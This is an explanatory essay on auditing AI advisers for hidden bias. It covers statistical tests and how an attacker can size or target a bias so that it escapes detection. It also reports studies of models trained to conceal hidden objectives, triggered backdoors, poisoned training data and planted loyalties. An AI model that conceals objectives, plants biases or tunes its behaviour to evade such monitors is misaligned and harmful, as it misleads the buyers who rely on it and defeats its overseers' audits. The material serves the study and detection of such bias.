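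Hundreds of prompts were enough because the changes were large compared with the random variation. Detecting a 1% bias in a purchasing adviser would take more, even under ideal conditions. Richter and colleagues also acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that it needs a reliable way to score the behaviour. To test for bias, a company could use the signed error, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the score. If it used the size of the error instead, it could miss a bias that hardly changed the errors' typical size.

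An attacker can also exploit a tolerance. If the company decides that a bias of up to 0.5% doesn't matter, an attacker can keep a 0.4% bias indefinitely without the test accumulating evidence against it. Over a million contracts, that bias would amount to 4,000 contracts.

Later research has used similar tests to check whether a provider is secretly serving a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at producing random numbers, each in its own way. When a different model answered some of the queries, a betting test detected this more than 99% of the time, after an average of 28 queries for a model of another size from the same family and 68 for an unrelated one. It raised false alarms in 0.45% of cases with no substitution, compared with 2.35% for an older sequential test. But when the substitute differed only slightly, in a sampling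 setting, the test detected it less than 1% of the time within the 200 queries allowed.

*SLICE* (2026) tests another sequential method on the same problem, with 28,000 real replies per model and prompt. The two models' replies barely overlapped, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had produced it. Detecting biased advice is much harder because a single appraisal gives almost no evidence of bias. An operator could also bias the advice through the system prompt while serving the model it advertised. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extend these methods to adaptive audits and to streams of unstructured data.

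### How much an attacker can hide

An attacker who knows how many contracts the company will check can choose a bias small enough to escape detection. To calculate how much the attacker gains, we need to measure how much evidence of the bias each contract provides.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared as the penalty in preference tuning. For a single signed error x, the logarithm of how much more probable x is with the bias than without it is (b/σ²)(x − b/2), the quantity in the gambler's formula. If the bias is real, x averages b, so each contract provides b²/(2σ²) of evidence on average. For n contracts,

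evidence = nb² / (2σ²) = z² / 2

To keep the evidence below some fixed amount K, the attacker needs

b ≤ σ√(2K/n), so the total gain nb is at most σ√(2Kn)

The hidden bias shrinks as 1/√n and the total gain grows as √n. If the attacker accepts the bias that the two-sided test would detect with 80% probability (z = 2.80, so K = 3.92), the limits for the purchasing adviser are:

| Contracts checked | Largest bias | Total gain, in contracts' worth | Total from a fixed 1% bias |
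|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.28% | 28 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028% | 280 | 10,000 |

With 10,000 contracts, the total gain is $2.8 million. Random errors alone typically move the total by the value of about 10 contracts, so the attacker is hiding a gain worth 28 contracts within that ordinary variation.

A cautious attacker would not accept an 80% chance of detection. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) measures detectability by how far the sum of a test's false alarm and miss rates falls below 1, the sum that pure guessing gives. If the attacker wants that sum to be at least 0.9 even for the best possible test, z can't exceed about 0.25, and the gain from 10,000 contracts falls to 2.5 contracts' worth. This caution reduces the gain by a factor of ten or more, but the gain still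 grows only with the square root of n.

Ramtin and colleagues found a similar limit for an attacker facing a CUSUM chart. They assumed the attacker knows γ, the chart's average time between false alarms, and chooses a constant bias based on it. Their formulas give the following results for a purchasing department with γ = 10,000.

| Bias | Average contracts until the alarm | Average gain by then, in contracts' worth |
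|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 605 | 6.1 |
| 0.33% | 2,310 | 7.7 |
| 0.1% | 5,630 | 5.6 |
| 0.01% | 9,370 | 0.9 |

The chart detects a large bias before the attacker can gain much. A bias of 0.01% lasts almost as long as the average wait for a false alarm, γ, so the chart is practically useless against it, but the attacker gains little from a bias that small. The best bias for the attacker lies in between and shrinks as 1/√γ, while the gain grows as √γ. In a follow-up, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) studied observations that arrive one at a time. They proved that the detection delay is proportional to γ if the attacker's bias shrinks quickly enough as γ grows, but grows only with the logarithm of γ if the bias is fixed.

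The table assumes that the company has tuned its chart to the attacker's exact bias, which it wouldn't know, but tuning doesn't matter much here. If the company keeps the chart it set up for a 1% bias, the attacker does best with a bias of about 0.3%, which gains roughly 8.9 contracts' worth before the alarm. A bigger risk is that the company mistakes the alarm for one of the false alarms it expected and restarts the chart, which lets the attacker begin again.

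### Stealthy attacks in control engineering

Engineers who protect power grids and factories had studied the same trade-off before language models became advisers. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) considered an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine, while the machine's controller can apply any test to noisy measurements. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, roughly, the evidence against it grows by no more than ε per time step. They proved that the damage has an upper limit, that this limit rises with ε, and that an attacker who leaves no evidence can do no damage.

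*Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) studies attackers who add a constant bias to a machine's sensor readings. The evidence of an attack at any moment is ½r′Σ⁻¹r, where r is the list of shifts that the attack causes in the monitored signals and Σ describes the signals' random variation. For one signal with a shift of b and a variance of σ², this is b²/(2σ²), exactly the same as the evidence of biased advice from one contract. Dong and Teixeira use the formula to design a monitor that makes the hardest-to-detect attack of a given impact as easy to detect as possible. For a company, this would mean reducing random error first in the types of contract where a costly bias would be easiest to hide.

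The connection is also looser because Bai and colleagues limit the evidence per step, not the total. The purchasing adviser's 1% bias provides 0.005 of evidence per contract, so it would count as 0.005-stealthy forever, even though a company could detect it with 785 contracts. Khazraei and Pajic point out this weakness in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) and limit the total evidence instead, as the √n calculation does.

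The best attack also depends on what the attacker wants. Bai and colleagues measure damage by the squared error, and the attack that maximizes it adds random noise that averages zero. In the purchasing example, an attacker limited to 0.005 of evidence per contract could raise the mean squared error by about 15% with extra noise, but by only 1% with a steady bias. A saboteur would therefore add noise, while a supplier would still prefer the steady bias.

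Khazraei and Pajic also show that the √n limit can fail completely. They studied machines that are unstable without constant correction, such as a pendulum balanced upside down. An attacker who controls all the sensors starts with a tiny falsification and adjusts it as the machine drifts, so that the readings still look normal. The attacker can keep the total evidence as low as they like while the damage grows without limit. In their simulation, the pendulum fell over while the monitor's readings hardly changed. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the machine. In purchasing, the closest counterpart to this attacker would be a supplier who can falsify the later audits as well as bias the appraisals.

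### The square-root law of covert communication

In covert communication, a sender tries to transmit a message too faint for an observer to distinguish from background noise. Under the *square-root law*, as Yu and colleagues state it, a sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a channel while keeping the observer's error rates close to those of guessing. The sender has to reduce the signal's power at least as fast as 1/√n. If the power falls more slowly, detection becomes practically certain as n grows.

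Both limits come from spreading a fixed amount of evidence over n observations, and both totals grow as √n, but the bias has to shrink faster than the covert signal's amplitude. The signal varies randomly in both directions, and the evidence per use is proportional to the square of the signal's power, so its power falls as 1/√n. Power is amplitude squared, so the amplitude falls only as 1/n^(1/4). The size of the bias has to fall as 1/√n because the bias always points the same way, which makes it easier to detect.

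*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer every advantage, including knowledge of the timing and of any public signal sent alongside the hidden one. The observer subtracts everything predictable before looking for the message. The square-root law still holds, and the remaining noise determines how much information can be hidden. The equivalent in purchasing is to correct the appraisals for known causes of error before testing them. Halving the remaining random error would halve the amount an attacker can hide.

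They also found that the sender should put more power into the periods with the most noise. Similarly, for a given amount of total evidence, the attacker gains most if the bias in each type of contract is proportional to σ². If machinery contracts have twice the random error of stationery contracts, the attacker should give them four times the bias. An auditor who checks only the predictable purchases would miss most of the bias.

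Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the observer knows the noise level. The √n limit for biased advice depends on a similar assumption, that the company knows a fair adviser's average error. If the "true" values could be 0.2% too low on average, the company can't distinguish a 0.2% bias from a flaw in its own measurements, however many contracts it checks. The attacker's gain then grows in proportion to n. Over a million contracts, it would be the value of 2,000 contracts, compared with 280 in the table.

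### Late and missing outcomes

All these calculations assume that the company learns the true value of every contract promptly, but it often learns much later or not at all. Suppose it buys 10,000 contracts a year and learns what each was worth two years after signing. By the time the 785th outcome arrives, the company has bought nearly 21,000 contracts and overpaid by about $21 million. The earliest outcomes may also be unrepresentative. If failed contracts end first, a fair adviser will appear to overvalue contracts until the successful ones finish.

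The company may never learn what rejected offers were worth, in which case it can check the adviser only on the offers it accepted. Suppose every offer is priced at $100,000 and worth exactly that, and the company accepts those the adviser values at $100,000 or more. A fair adviser with a 10% random error will overvalue the accepted offers by 8.0% on average, because the company has selected the offers with positive errors. With a 1% upward bias, the average rises to 8.4%. A company that expected an average error of zero would wrongly conclude that a fair adviser was biased. Even if it knew to expect 8.0%, it would measure the 1% bias as only about 0.4%.

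As with the rejected suppliers in the earlier example, the remedy is to accept some offers at random, this time chosen from all the offers, and to test only those. If the company accepted one offer in fifty this way, it would need about 39,000 offers to obtain 785 usable outcomes.

### Changing cases and changing models

An adviser's average error can change because the mix of cases changes, even if the adviser stays the same. Suppose it overvalues construction contracts by 2% and undervalues software contracts by 2%. If the company buys equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If construction rises to three-quarters of its purchases, the average becomes +1%, and the test detects a bias that seems new. Testing each type of contract separately would have shown both errors from the start.

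Errors with a shared cause are a bigger problem for the test. With the outdated steel price from the earlier example, an ordinary test of 10,000 contracts would wrongly flag a fair adviser as biased in about 85% of years, because it assumes the contracts' errors are independent. More contracts from the same year won't help. If each year brings a new shared error, the company needs about eight years of data to detect a 1% bias with 80% power.

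The adviser itself may also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines how long a fairness audit's results stay valid when the provider can change the model it serves. It compares responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 36 startup founders' names, collected about a year apart, using nine comparisons between groups. A joint test found a change (p = 0.005), but with the names treated as the independent units, no single comparison was significant after correction for the nine tests. The audit could rule out a moderate change in five comparisons, including the one for women, but it couldn't rule out a small change in any of the nine. The first set of responses included no record from the provider of which model produced them, so the identification relies on the researchers' own code.

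A company in the same position would have to start counting again after every update, because outcomes from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. If updates arrive more often than once every 785 contracts, the company may never have enough outcomes to test any one version for a 1% bias.

### A bias in the baseline

A test for change can't detect a bias that was there at the start. If an attacker poisoned the approved version of a model, the behaviour-shift test will pass any later version that behaves the same way. A company makes the same mistake if it treats an adviser's average error in the first year as normal and then checks only for departures from it.

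Comparing the appraisals with true values avoids this problem only if those values are independent of the adviser. If the company pays the appraised amount and its accountants record that price as the contract's value, every signed error is zero, and the comparison will not reveal the bias however many contracts it includes. The company needs a measure that neither the adviser nor the supplier can influence, such as a resale price or an independent valuation of a random sample of contracts.

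## Detecting a bias when the right answers are unknown

A company may never learn what its contracts were worth, and many questions people ask advisers, such as which phone to buy, have no agreed right answer. A tester can still look for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the advice changes.

### The swap test

Suppose the company wants to know whether its adviser favours supplier A over supplier B. A swap test has four steps:

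1. Take two competing offers, one from each supplier, and ask the adviser to choose.
2. Exchange the names and nothing else, so that A's offer carries B's name and B's offer carries A's. Ask again.
3. Note whether the adviser chose a different offer the second time. If it did, the same name won both times, and the change counts towards that name.
4. Repeat with many pairs of offers, and compare the changes towards A with the changes towards B.

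An adviser that ignores names may still change its choice at random when the names are swapped, but those changes should favour each supplier about equally often. If it picks the first offer with probability p whatever the names are, it picks A both times with probability p(1 − p), and B both times with the same probability.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 pairs and the recommendation changes in 60 of them, 42 towards A and 18 towards B. The difference, in standard deviations, is

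z = (42 − 18) / √60 ≈ 3.1

An adviser that ignored names would produce a split this uneven only about three times in 1,000. But the preference is small. A won 1,024 of the 2,000 recommendations, or 51.2%. If the company's real decisions resemble the test pairs, A gains about 120 extra contracts in every 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the company tested only these two suppliers. If A and B were one of 100 pairs of names it tested, the Bonferroni correction would require a z of 3.48, and this result would not be significant.

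A swap test can need much less data than a test on known outcomes, because each offer appears under both names and any lasting error in judging the offer itself cancels. In the two-bidder example, where the adviser had a 1% tilt towards A and no random error, about one pair in ten would change, always towards A. Six changes in the same direction would be significant at the 5% level, and the company could expect to see them after about 60 pairs, without waiting for any contract to finish.

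The tester has to keep the offers in the same order when changing the names. If every request lists A first, an adviser that prefers whichever offer comes first will appear to prefer A. The tester also has to replace addresses, product names and anything else that identifies the supplier.

### What a name tells the adviser

Swapping two suppliers' names won't reveal a bias that doesn't depend on names. If the adviser overvalues every supplier's contracts by 1%, the error is the same after the swap. The test would also miss a bias toward long service guarantees, because the guarantee stays with the offer when the names change.

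A preference found by a swap test may still be reasonable. For example, A may deliver on time more often than B, and the adviser may have learned this from news reports or old files. The name would then be relevant information, even though the rest of the offer stays the same.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose among ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. One had the name of a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 trials.

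It's hard to call a preference for the famous brand an error, because a shopper who knew nothing else about ten creams might also choose the brand they had heard of, and might be right to. Chu and Hou report evidence against a general penalty for unfamiliar names, but their evidence doesn't show whether the famous brand is the better buy.

The models' preference for real brands mostly disappeared when the products differed. In a direct comparison where an invented brand had the better specifications, the models chose the real brand in less than 5% of trials. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for the models to choose the invented brand half the time.

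The result of a swap test therefore depends heavily on which pairs the tester chooses. The famous brand would seem to always win if the products were identical, and its name would seem to hardly matter if they clearly differed in quality. To estimate how many sales the brand gains in practice, the tester would have to take the pairs from real decisions.

A company can partly separate reputation from bias by adding each supplier's delivery and defect records to the offers, then swapping only the names. If the preference for A disappears, the adviser was probably using the name as a substitute for the record. If it remains, the adviser either has a bias or has information the company left out.

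### Choosing a baseline

To detect a bias that affects all suppliers, the company needs something to compare the adviser with. An earlier version of the adviser is a useful baseline only if that version was fair. If the new version's appraisals are 1% higher, the update may have introduced a bias or removed one, so the comparison is more informative if the company has checked the old version against known outcomes.

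Using other developers' models as the baseline assumes that they don't share the bias, but models often make the same mistakes, and they also share tastes. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), researchers asked a panel of models to name a brand in each of 42 product categories, and 76% of answers gave the panel's most common brand for the category. When the researchers asked for recommendations and then a single pick, the most common brand changed in 26 categories, including from Starbucks to Stumptown for coffee and from Doritos to KIND for snacks.

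Comparing an adviser with such a panel could expose a preference that only this adviser has, which would help if someone had tampered with the adviser. The comparison would miss a preference that the whole panel shares, because that preference would look normal.

The baseline also has to come from the same kind of question as the one being tested. A model's final pick matched the brand it had named earlier only 31% of the time. Asking a model for its favourite therefore predicts its advice poorly, so the experiments on hidden preferences for countries and animals call for caution.

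Independent experts could value a sample of the contracts. But if they also overvalue contracts by 1%, perhaps because they rely on the same published prices, the adviser will look unbiased. The experts should work without seeing the adviser's appraisals, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiments often followed the AI's suggestions.

Experts' random errors are less of a problem because they average out, but they increase the number of contracts needed to detect a bias, as errors in a later audit do.

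### Auditing what consumers see

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, September 2026) is an audit of the product advice that consumers get. The researchers asked each of 117 questions written by real users three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and in Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview above its results. They also sent the questions to OpenAI's and Google's APIs, through which other software uses the models.

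To compare two answers to the same question, they divided the number of products in both answers by the number in either.

| Service | Product overlap between repeats | Stated a first-person preference | Called a product the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18% | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini | 29% | 7% | 43% |
| AI Overviews | 42% | 2% | 48% |

With an 18% overlap, two lists of five products would share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's repeated answers still differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's. ChatGPT was the least likely to recommend the same products again, even though it presented products as its own picks more often than the others did.

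This variation can hide a small preference in a swap test, even though the random changes split evenly on average. If it raised the number of changed recommendations from 60 to 400 while the excess towards A stayed at 24, z would fall from 3.1 to 1.2. The tester would then need more pairs, or several answers to each question.

Testers often use an API because it is easier to automate than a website, but the two can behave differently. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent a question to ChatGPT's website and API moments apart, the answers shared 12% of the web domains they displayed as sources. Two answers from the website shared 26%, and two from the API shared 38%, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. Gemini showed a similar pattern.

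This comparison covered sources, not products, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API used the same model. Even so, a fair result from an API is weak evidence that the website is fair.

The audit did not test whether any service favoured a particular brand. A swap test would be difficult because the chatbot finds products on the web, where a tester can't exchange the names. The tester could count how often each brand appears, but would need a baseline to judge whether a brand appears too often.

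Better access to data may help. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which obliges OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. If that access included the search results the model reads, researchers could swap the names in those results to test for bias.

### Comparing written answers

Choices between A and B are easy to count, but advice is often several paragraphs long and worded differently each time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for whether a change to the question shifts the whole range of answers.

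The tester collects the same number of answers to the original question and to the changed one. A separate program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the embeddings are. Similarities among answers to the original question show how much the advice varies when the question stays the same. The tester then measures the gap between these similarities and the similarities between answers to the original question and answers to the changed one.

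To find out whether chance could have caused the gap, the tester mixes all the answers together, deals them into two random groups and measures the gap again. If the change had no effect, the real grouping would be just another random deal. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles produces a gap as large as the observed one, p is 0.001. The test works without the right answers or access to the model's parameters, and it can also compare two versions of a model on one question.

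A small p means that the change affected the meaning of the answers. A large p is less informative. Rauba and colleagues point out that the answers may still have shifted, either too little to detect or in a way the similarity measure can't capture. For example, an extra caveat about one product might hardly change a paragraph's embedding, even though caveats were one of the features linked to sponsored choices in the e-book experiment.

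The gap also has no direction, so this test alone can't identify which supplier benefits. To find out, a judge could score each answer as supporting or opposing A, and the tester could apply the same shuffling to the average score. Swapping supplier names also changes the names in the answers, and the test may detect only that change. To avoid this, the tester could replace the names with neutral labels before comparing the answers.

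### Audits of a hidden objective

The tests described so far only involve asking the model questions. Developers, and sometimes outside auditors, can also examine the model's parameters and training data.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much this helps. They taught a language model about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to write answers that exploit such biases. They then trained it to conceal this objective. The resulting adviser's answers favoured an imaginary scoring system at the user's expense.

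Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it, but one team's result can't prove that limited access caused the failure.

AI agents have since attempted the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to inspect the model's internal activity. It succeeded in only 13% of its runs, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

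Later evidence suggests that good questions can be more useful than internal tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All the models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

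With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, which raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Tools for inspecting internal activity did worse. They helped with some models but slightly reduced success with those most strongly trained against confessing.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Marks and colleagues, because the successful human teams had the training data and none of the AuditBench tools provided it. The data may have been more useful than access to the parameters. *Pando* (2026) adds that auditors can often draw out hidden information by asking unlimited questions, which makes it hard to measure what examining the model's internals contributes.

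AuditBench's scoring would be too lenient for a company that wants to know whether its adviser is biased. An investigator with ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates also don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

It is also unclear how well these methods would work on biases that nobody planted (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find because the training that creates them is so narrow.

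### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for what the latest training changed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing which questions to ask.

At each point in a text, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. The auditor runs the old and new versions of the model on the same ordinary text, such as a sample of web pages, and subtracts the old scores from the new ones. The auditor then lists the tokens whose scores rose the most at each position. Tokens that appear on many lists give a clue to the new training, even if the text is unrelated to it. Kocher and colleagues suggest listing 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

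In a public replication of the model, which had 52 biases and had also learned to hide them, a single pass of the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was near the top, as was "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another bias. Different texts revealed different biases. Spanish text, for example, brought up colour words, which matched a bias about colours in Spanish answers.

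In separate tests on models with narrow extra training, the method found more relevant tokens than an earlier technique, and an AI investigator given those tokens identified the subject of the training more accurately. This advantage held even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

A success rate of one-third is impressive for a method that uses no targeted questions, but a relevant token is only a hint. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of biases they already had. Without that list, an auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model was adding it to recipes, and that this was a problem. Some matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a bias about discussions of technology.

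For the purchasing adviser, the method might reveal a supplier's name if a preference for that supplier had been planted. It might miss a general 1% overvaluation, which need not be associated with any particular word. The method also requires the next-token scores of both versions, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Biases that questions may never reach

Repeated questioning can expose an always-on bias because every relevant answer provides some evidence, but a triggered bias produces no evidence until a question happens to include the trigger. If the trigger appears in one question in 1,000, a tester who samples at random needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Measuring a small effect would take many more. Repeating a test set that lacks the trigger won't reveal the bias.

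AuditBench contains examples of both kinds. Using ordinary chat, the investigator reliably identified models that flattered every user, but rarely identified those that gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the model treated them. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

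A company is more likely to find a trigger if it tests the adviser on real offers from its own files, which may contain triggers that no tester would think of. These tests won't reveal a trigger that an attacker hasn't used yet.

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that narrow hidden loyalties were hard to find by questioning alone, but that monitoring the training data identified poisoned examples.

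Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will find.

### Finding a bias and proving intent

Suppose every test shows that the adviser favours A. The company has then found a bias but doesn't know what caused it. The training text may have mentioned A more often, or A may have posted flattering comments about itself. The operator may earn a commission on A's sales. A rival could also have planted the preference to get A into trouble.

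Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely:

odds of planting after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if someone planted the bias / probability if it arose by accident)

A planted bias and an accidental bias of the same size are equally likely to produce the 42–18 split, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the company thought an accident was nine times as likely as an attack before the swap test, it should still think so afterwards.

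Further tests can show where the bias enters. The company can repeat the swap test with the adviser's memory cleared, then without web search, and the operator can repeat it without the standing instructions. If the preference disappears when the memory is empty, a saved entry probably caused it. The entry might have come from a "Summarize with AI" button that an employee clicked in good faith, or it might record an employee's own preference for A.

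Some findings are much more likely if someone planted the bias. A preference that appears only after a rare, meaningless string is hard to explain as an accident, and so is a batch of training examples from one contractor that all praise the same shop. These findings still don't identify who was responsible, since the contractor may have copied the examples from elsewhere. A supplier's profits don't prove its guilt either, because it can benefit from a bias without knowing that the bias exists.

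The company can stop the harm without knowing its cause by removing suppliers' names from the offers before the adviser reads them, though the adviser then can't use whatever it knows about their reputations. To accuse someone, the company would need records of who supplied the training data, who changed the adviser's instructions or memory, and when.
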